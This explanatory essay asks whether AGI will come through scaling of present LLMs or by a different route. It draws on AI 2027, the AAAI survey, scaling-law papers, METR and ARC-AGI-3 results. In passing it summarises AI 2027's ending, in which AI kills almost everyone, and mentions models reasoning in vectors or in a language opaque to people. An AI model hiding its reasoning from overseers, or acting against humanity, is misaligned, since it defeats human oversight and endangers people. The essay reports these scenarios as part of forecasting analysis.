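# Will Advanced AI Arrive by the Route Experts Predict?

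## What it means for AI to arrive by an unexpected route

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people do. Forecasts of AGI usually come with a date, which gets most of the attention. Nearly all of them also assume a route to AGI, and for most forecasters today that route starts from the large neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A forecaster could be right that AGI is coming, and even about the decade, but wrong about how it will arrive. In that case, governments would have watched the wrong companies and indicators, and safety researchers would have spent years studying the wrong kind of system.

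A route is the method, or the chain of developments, by which a technology first comes to work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and people checked, separates three events: a capability exists somewhere, products come to use it, and society changes measurably. The review points out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The route concerns only the first of these events.

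*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) finds no agreed definition of AGI and compares the companies' versions. OpenAI defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Google as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Microsoft describes the usual understanding as matching human performance at all tasks. The choice of definition can determine which routes count as reaching AGI. The researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and objects that developers can produce high scores with enough data and practice. A route that relies on this might reach AGI by OpenAI's definition without ever meeting Chollet's definition of intelligence.

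Most forecasters assume that advanced AI will arrive by the present route, which starts with a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, without a programmer writing the rules. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes how such a model develops. Early in training, it has something like reflexes, such as producing "you" after "Pleased to meet". After roughly an internet's worth of text, it holds a vast amount of knowledge, because knowledge helps with prediction. Developers then train it to follow instructions. They also use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward instead of by copying examples: the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and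 a change to the weights makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Finally, developers add tools, such as web search and a place to run code.

Much of the progress along this route has come from scaling, which means using more computation, data and parameters with broadly the same method. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as many.

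### The route in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is also the obvious example of a leading scenario, meaning a detailed, published account of AGI's arrival that many forecasters and officials use. A small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that its readers number in the millions and include US Vice President Vance. Sarma and colleagues call it the most detailed public statement of the view that scaling and AI-assisted research will yield AGI within a few years.

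The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. In 2025 it builds data centres large enough for a training run of 10²⁸ operations, 500 times as many as GPT-4's, and trains a model called Agent-1 mainly to be good at AI research. Coding is the first part of that research to be automated. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland explain that this is partly because code is an easy domain for automatic feedback and the company's own programs supply training data. Lifland adds a strategic reason in the AXRP podcast episode *50* (2026), which is that automated coding leads to automated AI research. Improvement could then become very fast, because each system helps to build a better one.

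AI 2027 measures the effect as a multiplier on algorithmic progress, or getting more ability out of the same computation. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes a week and a half of this progress in a week.

| Date in the scenario | System | What changes in the method | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Larger training run, with an emphasis on AI research | 1.5 times |
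| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Near-continuous reinforcement learning, with new weights every day | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Reasoning in vectors instead of words; repeated distillation | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | New learning algorithms that need much less data | 50 times |

The turning point is Agent-3, a "superhuman coder" that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. Two inventions make Agent-3 possible. First, it feeds its internal vectors, which hold thousands of numbers, back into itself. This may carry forward over a thousand times as much information as reasoning in words, which passes on only one word-piece at a time, or about 17 bits. Second, OpenBrain uses distillation: it lets the model think for a long time, keeps the best results, trains the model to reach them quickly, and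 repeats. By September 2027 Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and in December OpenBrain has superintelligence, AI much better than the best human at every mental task. The scenario's two endings, in one of which the AI kills almost everyone, share the route through Agent-4 and branch only afterwards.

At publication, the authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They regard the forecast to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest because it mostly extends existing trends. Lifland says the team tried to write down what it thought most likely on the large points, then filled in details it knew were individually improbable. It would therefore be unfair to call the route wrong because Agent-3 came in June or had a different kind of memory.

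But the prediction is awkward to test, because the AI Futures Project counts "paradigm shifts" as algorithmic progress, and gives the switch from game-playing systems to LLMs as an example. It describes Agent-5, the system that Agent-4 designs, as "arguably a completely new paradigm, though neural networks will still be involved". On the predicted route, then, present methods carry AI as far as automated research, and the automated researchers find whatever else is needed. Almost any discovery would count as continuing that route if we read the prediction loosely, while on a strict reading the scenario itself departs from the present route before it ends.

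Which route led to AGI again depends on how AGI is defined. OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027, with a cheaper version of Agent-3 that outperforms the company's typical employee. Anyone who accepts that announcement will conclude that AGI came from an improved LLM. If AGI has to be better than every human expert at everything, it may not arrive until Agent-5, which is arguably something new.

### Three sizes of surprise

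The way out is to say in advance how large a departure counts.

The smallest surprise is a new component within neural networks. Developers keep the network and its basic training but add a part or a stage. Agent-3's reasoning in vectors is an example for anyone who had not expected it. Researchers at Meta had published a version in 2024, though as far as the AI Futures Project knew, no leading company was yet using it in its best models. "AI 2027" does not depend on this technique, and says that if it fails, something else may do the same job, such as an artificial language that is efficient for the model and opaque to people. The route it predicts could still hold after a good many surprises of this kind.

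A new learning method would be a larger change. Neural networks may remain, but they would no longer get their ability from text prediction followed by reinforcement learning. Sarma and colleagues describe one candidate, a system proposed by the Turing Award laureate Yann LeCun that would learn abstract representations of the world by observing it and would not generate text piece by piece. If AGI came from a system like that, today's leading companies might keep their chips and much of their staff, but they would have to replace the core of what they do.

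Largest of all is a route from outside mainstream AI research. The standard example is copying a brain: scanning one in enough detail to reproduce its workings in software, and then running the software. Success would depend on microscopes and neuroscience more than on machine learning. (Some forecasters use the brain only as a yardstick. They estimate how much computation a brain performs in order to guess how much an AI will need, and the AI they have in mind is an ordinary neural network.)

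People who don't distinguish these sizes misunderstand each other. Sarma and colleagues group a wide range of experts together as "paradigm shift advocates". Some of them expect improved architectures to close the gap, which is close to predicting a new component, while others expect a radical departure. Those who expect improved architectures may have more in common with experts who think scaling is nearly enough than with those who expect a radical departure.

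### A worked example: the reasoning models of 2024

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it gives an answer. OpenAI released the full version of its first one, o1, in December 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed a month later with R1, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider competitive with o1. Developers start with an ordinary LLM, give it problems whose answers can be checked, mostly in mathematics and programming, and use reinforcement learning to strengthen the chains that end in a correct answer. The resulting model performs better when it can use more computation on each question. Was this a new route, or the same one as before?

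The route was new if adding a new component is enough to make it so. A forecaster who predicted that scaling up text prediction would be enough by itself was wrong.

If a different route means a new learning method, reasoning models such as o1 probably arrived by the same route. They are still built on an LLM trained on text, and reinforcement learning is older than LLMs; DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo relied on it. One could fairly object that what was new in these models, the ability to work through a long problem, came from reward and not from prediction. If reward came to supply most of a system's ability, as it might in something like Agent-2, reinforcement learning would begin to look like a replacement for the older method rather than an addition to it. There is no sharp line between the two, but a reasonable test is whether the system would still work without the older method.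 By that test, o1 is an addition, because without the text training there would be almost nothing for the rewards to act on.

If an unexpected route means one from outside AI research, these models clearly did not arrive by one, because the same companies built them on the same kind of chips.

People who agree on all the facts can therefore reach different conclusions. Those who count new components will conclude that a surprise comes every few years and that another is due, while those who count only new learning methods will see one unbroken route from GPT-3 to the systems of 2026. A probability for "an unexpected route" is meaningless unless the forecaster says which size of change it covers. Sarma and colleagues say that arguably the central dispute in AGI forecasting is whether existing deep learning will suffice with more computation and data or whether AGI needs a fundamentally new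 approach. That dispute is mostly about changes of the middle size.

### Ranked low, or on no list

The reasoning models were new in one respect, but at least one forecaster had considered the idea about three years before o1. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that an earlier scenario, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, included both chains of written reasoning and the use of extra computation when answering. This is a forecaster's account of his own record, and the AI Futures Project concedes that the 2021 scenario also got many things wrong.

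A route can be unexpected in two ways. Forecasters may have listed it but given it too little weight. LeCun's proposal, for example, already has advocates and a research programme, so a forecaster who gave it a 5% chance and then saw it succeed would have misjudged a known candidate. Or no forecaster may have proposed the route, in which case it has no advocates to ask for results and no progress to follow. A careful forecaster can only allow for such routes by reserving some probability for "something else", and it is hard to say how much.

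A forecast does not list a route just by leaving a placeholder for it. For example, AI 2027 says that Agent-5 might be a new paradigm but does not specify which one. If Agent-5 turned out to rest on an idea that nobody had proposed by 2025, its route would count as unlisted.

The size of a surprise doesn't depend on whether anyone has already listed the route. Copying a brain would be the largest kind of surprise, yet people have discussed it for decades. A trick nobody has thought of yet for storing memories inside a network would be a fairly small surprise.

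### Doubt about the route and doubt about the date

*Timelines Forecast* (2025), the AI Futures Project's supplement to the scenario, gives median dates of 2028, 2030 and 2033 for a superhuman coder. The ranges around them start in 2026 or 2027 and end anywhere from 2040 to beyond 2050. This wide uncertainty could come almost entirely from how fast AI is improving and how capable it must become, rather than from the method used to build it. Lifland says his original model gave 45% weight to exponential growth in the length of task that AI can complete, 45% to faster growth and 10% to slower growth. He also says people disagree wildly about how capable a system must be before it can take over coding altogether.

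If AGI arrives in 2034 through automated coders and automated AI research, the scenario will have been right about the route but wrong about the date. If it arrives in December 2027 from a laboratory that trains its systems quite differently, the scenario will have been right about the date but wrong about the route. A delay is therefore only weak evidence about the route. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that progress is at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace, as one would expect if the route were right but somewhat longer than forecast.

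The two doubts are related. A missing ingredient would usually delay AGI, and the AI Futures Project, the team behind the scenario, takes that possibility seriously. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) asks whether the current paradigm can reach AGI or lacks something important, such as continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience after deployment. But a better method could also bring AGI sooner than scaling would have. Someone who becomes less sure of the current route should therefore widen their range of dates in both directions, rather than automatically move the whole range later.

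Experts hold four positions on the route to AGI. Some expect present methods to be enough, with more scaling and a steady supply of smaller inventions. Some back a different method that already has advocates and a research programme. Some think no one has yet thought of the decisive method. Others think the route hardly matters for forecasting, because trends in computing power or measured ability show roughly when AGI will arrive, whichever method produces it first.

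## How expert opinion divides on the route

Sceptics of the present route often cite a figure of 76% from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a society for AI researchers. Its president at the time, Francesca Rossi, had brought together 24 experienced researchers to write a report on the future of the field, and she wanted the wider membership's opinion too. Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

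The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

The 76% rejected a narrower claim than it might seem, since scaling keeps broadly the same method. A researcher could answer "very unlikely", and so count towards the 76%, while expecting AGI to come from an LLM with one important addition, such as a lasting memory. Someone who thinks neural networks are a mistake, or that nobody will ever build AGI, could give the same answer.

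The panel's list of what AI lacked is similarly mixed. According to The Decoder, it included long-term planning, continual learning, a structured memory of past events, causal reasoning and interaction with the physical world. Developers might supply the memory by adding a component to an LLM, while a proper grasp of cause and effect might require a new way of learning.

### What the press made of it

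AAAI asked about current AI approaches in general, which would cover not only language models but also, for example, robots that learn by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of the 475 researchers were doubtful about scaling "large language models". The Decoder described the question correctly in its text but put "language models" in its headline.

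Fortune (2025) got the wording right and presented the result as support for LeCun, who had said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI. This is fair, since anyone who doubts all current approaches should also doubt LLMs. But readers who see the result described as being about LLMs could easily conclude that the respondents had more faith in some other existing method, though the respondents did not say this.

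Other paraphrases change the meaning more. Brodsky wrote in *Beyond big models*, an article on IBM's website, that most of the surveyed researchers believe deep learning alone isn't enough for AGI. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, so it covers LLMs and most alternatives to them. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* likewise reported that the vast majority of AAAI's members had rejected neural networks alone as a way to match human intelligence.

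These writers may have had a different result in mind. AAAI also asked what share of an AI's techniques would need to be symbolic for it to reach human-level reasoning, and 61.8% of respondents said at least half. Symbolic AI works with explicit rules and logical relationships, such as "a daughter is a child", that people usually write for it. But this question was about reasoning, not AGI, and only slightly over 55% of respondents, or about 260 people, chose to answer the questions on reasoning.

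"Half symbolic" is also hard to define. AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out promising branches in a symbolic tree of possible moves. An LLM that writes a short Python program and runs it leaves the calculation to a symbolic system. If that counts, today's chatbots already have some of what these respondents wanted.

Respondents chose their topics, so fewer than 475 may have answered the AGI question. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI (AI with a physical body). Even with 150 answers, random error would be about seven percentage points either way, which would still leave a clear majority. Self-selection is a more serious problem because a larger sample doesn't remove it. AAAI warns of this in its own results on embodied AI.

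The survey is also old by the standards of the field. When AAAI published it in March 2025, Live Science cited flattening test scores and the absence of GPT-5 as signs that scaling was running out. OpenAI has since released GPT-5. Sarma and colleagues cite a set of tests, adapted from human psychological tests, on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with 100% representing AGI. Long-term memory was still a critical weakness for GPT-5.

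That is strong evidence against a plateau but much weaker evidence against the view of the 76%. Part of the progress since GPT-4 came from reasoning models, and the full version of o1 was only three months old when the report came out. Some respondents may have counted such models as a current approach, while others may have seen them as the sort of new idea needed beyond scaling. Anyone answering the same question today would be judging a different set of "current approaches".

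### A share of respondents is not a probability

If every AI researcher thought scaling had a 40% chance of yielding AGI, all of them would answer "unlikely" when asked whether it will. A newspaper could then report that 100% of experts doubt scaling, without mentioning the 40% chance they give it.

If "unlikely" means any probability below 50%, and the other 24% of respondents would all give 50% or more, the average probability could be anywhere from 12% to nearly 62%. It would be 12% if the doubters all meant zero and the others all meant 50%, and nearly 62% if the doubters were all just under 50% and the others were certain. The true average is presumably well inside that range, since some of the doubters chose "very unlikely", but we can't work out where from the 76% alone.

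### Forecasters at 95%

Barnett asked users of Metaculus, a website that combines probability forecasts, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* In November 2024, the 267 forecasters gave a median probability of 95% and a mean of about 85%. Half of them gave 95% or more, so if every forecast counted equally, the other half must have averaged only 70–75%. A sizeable minority therefore had real doubts, which the median does not show.

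One person could agree with both the forecasters' 95% and the researchers' 76%, though the figures seem to conflict. Someone might give a 20% chance to AGI from scaling alone, 75% to AGI from deep learning plus something new, and 5% to AGI from anything else. That person would tick "unlikely" on AAAI's form and enter 95% on Metaculus. The table shows how different ways of reaching AGI would probably count.

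| How AGI first arrives | Was scaling current approaches enough? | Is it based on deep learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger versions of the models of early 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| An LLM with a new kind of lasting memory | No | Yes |
| A neural network that learns mainly by observing the world, without text prediction | No | Yes |
| A system that is half neural network and half symbolic | No | Arguable |
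| A copy of a human brain in software | No | No |

The answers differ in the second and third rows. AAAI's doubters could be right even if AGI required only a new component, the smallest surprise. Barnett's forecasters would be wrong only if AGI came from outside deep learning, or perhaps from a hybrid. Neither figure gives the probability of a new learning method that still uses neural networks, the middle-sized change that experts argue about most.

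Barnett's question is also conditional on AGI arriving. A researcher who thinks nobody will ever build it would be among AAAI's 76%, but might still say that if someone did, deep learning would be the most likely route.

The two groups may still disagree. Many of the AAAI respondents who wanted at least half of a reasoning system to be symbolic would probably give deep learning much less than 95%, unless they counted a hybrid as deep learning.

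A narrower question on the same site produced a lower figure. The transformer is the network design behind today's LLMs, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. In *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*, Aldred and elifland asked about the position on 1 January 2027. In autumn 2024 the forecast stood at 72%. Only 13 people had answered, so this is weak evidence, but their forecast left a 28% chance that transformers would lose their lead in little over two years. Someone could hold that view and still be 95% confident in deep learning, because whatever replaced the transformer might well be another neural network.

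A better poll would offer answers in between. Respondents could say whether they expect AGI to come from deep learning with small variations, from one to three further insights as important as deep learning, or only after more than three. People would still argue over which insights are that important, but the poll would at least separate researchers who expect one more good idea from those who expect the field to start again.

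### The RAND typology

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters into scaling maximalists, paradigm shift advocates and economic skeptics. The first two camps disagree about the route. Scaling maximalists think present methods will be enough with more computation and data, while paradigm shift advocates think something fundamental is missing. Economic skeptics instead argue about how quickly capable AI would change the economy. They can point to the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first firms adopted electric power.

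The typology therefore fits the four positions on the route only loosely. It groups people who back a particular alternative with people who think no one has yet thought of the decisive method, though the two groups would watch for different things. It also has no obvious place for forecasters who think the route hardly matters.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that the central disagreement is whether present methods are enough to produce advanced AI. That judgement is reasonable, but they don't count how many experts hold each view. Their own evidence also shows that much of the disagreement over dates comes from wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Both questions were in the same survey, so new information could hardly explain the 69-year gap. But Sarma and colleagues report that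 substantial disagreement remains when people share a definition and look at the same data, so wording can't be the only cause.

The review should be read with some care because language models did most of the drafting, and at least one inconsistency matters here. The summary defines high-level machine intelligence as machines outperforming humans at every task, but a later chapter defines it as doing most human professions as well as a typical person, which is much easier to achieve. The typology is probably more reliable than the details. The people acknowledged for their comments include Kokotajlo, who wrote AI 2027, and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. The two disagree about most of this.

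Asking expert panels about the route to AGI could settle how much beliefs about the route influence beliefs about dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes one round of an expert panel, from November and December 2025. The panelists were AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The questions it describes were about test scores, hiring, company valuations and data centres, and none were about the method by which AGI would arrive.

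The panelists' written reasons show why a forecast alone reveals little about the thinking behind it. Some explained high valuations and the rush to build data centres as a bubble. Others expected AI agents to bring companies far more revenue without more staff. Forecasts of AGI could hide similar differences. Two people might both say 2040, one because she expects scaling to work slowly and the other because he expects a new method to appear in the 2030s, so averaging their dates would give no information about the route.

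### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Two-thirds of AAAI's respondents worked mainly in universities, and according to AAAI's report, the leading models are too large and costly for universities to develop. Most academics will therefore have no part in building AGI if scaling is enough, but their work may be crucial if AGI needs new ideas. That gives them a reason to hope that scaling fails, though it doesn't show that the hope affected their answers.

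The organisers also had commitments to particular approaches. Rossi is a Fellow at IBM, and she told Brodsky about a project there that combines fast pattern recognition with explicit, rule-based reasoning. The chapter on reasoning in AAAI's report also leans towards formal methods. Only 37.4% of respondents thought a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning, and only 23.7% thought it must use a formal system and solver. The chapter presents these results as a sign that researchers should better communicate the importance of formal methods, without discussing whether the respondents might be right.

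Most respondents (70%) opposed pausing AI research until safety mechanisms were in place. But van der Weij notes that 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing AGI.

The companies have more money at stake and the opposite incentive. In early 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that systems pointing to AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said it could come as early as 2026. Fortune remarked that such predictions help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing and energy. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organise the AAAI report, told Live Science that the companies had invested too much to admit a mistake. But a large investment can also be a sign of sincere belief, and Sarma and colleagues count it as useful evidence because investors lose their own money if they are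 wrong.

Everyone has some interest in the answer, so past accuracy is a better guide than motive. Experts have sometimes underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and would reach 33% only by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 had scored 33% by the time the Institute published the results. The Institute's researchers had already found that experts underestimated progress on three other tests. This is only a modest reason to discount experts' doubts about present methods, because 33% was five problems out of 15, and a model could solve all 15 and still lack the lasting memory that AAAI's panel thought necessary.

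Metaculus forecasters have little to gain except a reputation for accuracy, and crowds of skilled amateurs can match or beat experts on well-specified questions. Barnett's question is not well specified. Nobody can score the forecasts until AGI arrives, and if AGI is a hybrid, people will first have to agree on what "based on deep learning" means.

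## The case that present methods will be enough

People who expect present methods to reach AGI usually argue from past progress, without claiming to know how intelligence works. For years, systems have improved fairly steadily as developers added computation and data, and developers have overcome many of the obstacles that critics named. As Sarma and colleagues describe this view, scaling has worked over several orders of magnitude, and there is no principled reason to expect it to fail at any particular point. Current models are competent in coding, mathematics and medicine, which supporters take as a sign that the models have learned something general. On this view, AGI would need more computation and smaller improvements, but no new idea on the scale of deep learning.

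The smaller improvements include tools, document search and written chains of reasoning, so the position is wrong only if AGI needs a new learning method or something more radical. It is therefore much easier to defend than the claim AAAI's respondents doubted.

The obstacles that present methods have overcome include several hard exams. In 2020 GPT-3 scored about 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. By 2024 several models had passed 86%, close to human experts' score of about 90%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, scores rose from about 8% for o1 to 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Some critics also expected a shortage of text. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the good public text between 2026 and 2032, and models are still improving as that period begins. This list makes the argument look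 slightly stronger than it is, because it leaves out the obstacles that remain, such as lasting memory.

### Scaling laws

The regularity has a mathematical form. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss on text they had not seen. Loss measures how badly a model predicts. A model that gave the correct next word a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that word (the natural logarithm of 2), while one that gave it a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6. Researchers average this over a large body of text.

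They found that loss falls as a power of the computation used in training, provided that the developer divides it well between a larger model and more text:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C is the computation, and C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the developer splits text into pieces. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which reduces it by about 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation.

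Kaplan and colleagues found that the design of the network mattered surprisingly little. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. This supports the view that scale matters more than clever design, though almost all the designs they compared were versions of the transformer.

Halving a model's loss takes a million times the computation, but the total loss may matter less than its distance above the lowest possible loss. That minimum is above zero because nobody can predict every next word. If it is 1.7, which was Kaplan and colleagues' very rough estimate, then reducing a model's loss from 2.0 to 1.9 lowers the total by only 5% but removes a third of the avoidable error.

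Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the minimum into the formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the minimum, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. The second term shrinks as N grows, and the third shrinks as D grows.

They also changed the advice on how to use computation. Given ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by a little over three times each. The earlier team had used the same training schedule for every run, whatever its length, which made training on smaller amounts of text look less effective than it was. To test the new advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion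 word-pieces. It did better on a wide range of tasks than Gopher, an older model trained with the same amount of computation but with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion word-pieces. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, notes evidence that the new ratio isn't universal and that developers should use less text per parameter when the text is better.

The correction also undermined an early prediction of where scaling would stop. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their formulas contradicted each other for very large models, because one predicted a lower loss than the slowly growing amount of training text would allow. They estimated that the contradiction would appear at about 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there. GPT-4 used more than twenty times that much computation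 and was far better than GPT-3, which had used less than the estimated limit. Kaplan and colleagues had derived the limit carefully from data, but it depended on their advice to increase training text slowly, which Hoffmann and colleagues later showed was a mistake.

Nobody had a theory that would have exposed the mistake. This weakens the argument that no known principle sets a limit on scaling, because there is also none that guarantees scaling will continue. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of their scaling laws, which made it difficult to know when to trust them.

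### From lower loss to general ability

Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would make models better at useful tasks. They compared loss to economic growth, which can be smooth overall without indicating which technologies produced it.

Later work on particular tasks has been discouraging. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports that performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, stops improving on others and gets worse on others still. However, it found that a neural network trained on the records of earlier models could predict accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of about 2%, compared with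 3.6% for a standard curve. Performance on a task may therefore be predictable even when no simple formula fits it.

Loss is still informative about a model's abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. But those abilities may be hard to know in advance. Developers can forecast a larger model's loss fairly well, but nobody knows how low the loss must be for a model to run a business or a research programme. Scaling laws are good evidence that prediction will keep improving, but they can't show that better prediction leads to AGI.

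They also describe only the first stage of training, whereas much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, where returns follow a different curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-curve to the share of problems that a model solves:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling and B sets the steepness. C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its total gain. For example, a hypothetical model might start at 20% and have a ceiling of 60%, with B equal to 1.

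| Computation, as a multiple of C_mid | Score | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.6% | |
| 1 | 40.0% | 16.4 points |
| 10 | 56.4% | 16.4 points |
| 100 | 59.6% | 3.2 points |

The first three scores lie exactly on a straight line when each step is a tenfold increase. Extending that line gives about 73% for the next score, but the model would reach less than 60%. Critics say that you can't predict a plateau from the trend before it, and they are right about curves like this one.

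Researchers have run into this problem in practice. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) explains that the ceiling can't be reliably identified unless training runs long enough to approach it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that extrapolations to as much as twice the computation were highly reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning. AI 2027 assumes increases much larger than a doubling.

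Supporters of scaling can reply that better pretraining raises the ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that performance after reinforcement learning closely followed the loss a model had reached beforehand, so a model that predicts text better should also perform better after the later training. The ceiling seemed to follow the loss too, but the researchers could estimate it only for models with 20 million parameters, nearly nine thousand times smaller than GPT-3.

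### Measured progress to September 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines results from many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The highest score was about 126 when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and 150 when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's new model scored 167 (Epoch AI, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). The index shows no sign of a plateau, since the rise after GPT-5 works out at about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch measures since September 2024.

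In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The index does not show which method produced the gains, but reasoning models appeared later that year and probably account for part of the acceleration. The index is therefore good evidence that companies keep finding ways to improve their models, but much weaker evidence that they could have done so by scaling alone.

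METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this at 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, though a correction in March lowered recent figures by up to 20%. The length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and has grown faster since. Sarma and colleagues calculate that AI could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s on the slower trend, or as early as late 2026 or early 2027 on the faster one.

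METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR would need longer tasks to find out whether the trend has since continued, sped up or slowed down. The time horizon is also based on a 50% success rate, which is a low standard for work that nobody will check.

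### ARC-AGI

Chollet thinks practice can inflate a test score, so he designed the first ARC-AGI puzzles, published in 2019, to make practice much less useful. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule, which differs from puzzle to puzzle, and apply it to a new grid. Chollet expected scaling to fail because he thought LLMs mainly store and recombine patterns from their training data. A larger model would store more patterns, but it would still fail at a task unlike anything it had stored.

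The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and uses small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that people can solve every game. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to find out how many actions a person normally needs.

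The best score on ARC-AGI-3 in March was about 0.5%. Newer models did no better at first. ddxgz's blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

OpenAI advertised a higher score for Astra, 99.9%, using a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is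 between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

The harness mattered for the earlier model too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and compress its history. Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", compared with 35.2% on the standard one. Much of what these models lacked was a good way to keep their own work, and fairly ordinary software, at most a new component, could supply it.

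ARC Prize had expected that even models that solved a game would need many more actions than people. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It also invented a compact notation for recording objects, rules and plans in the games. This behavior looks much more like working out rules than recalling them.

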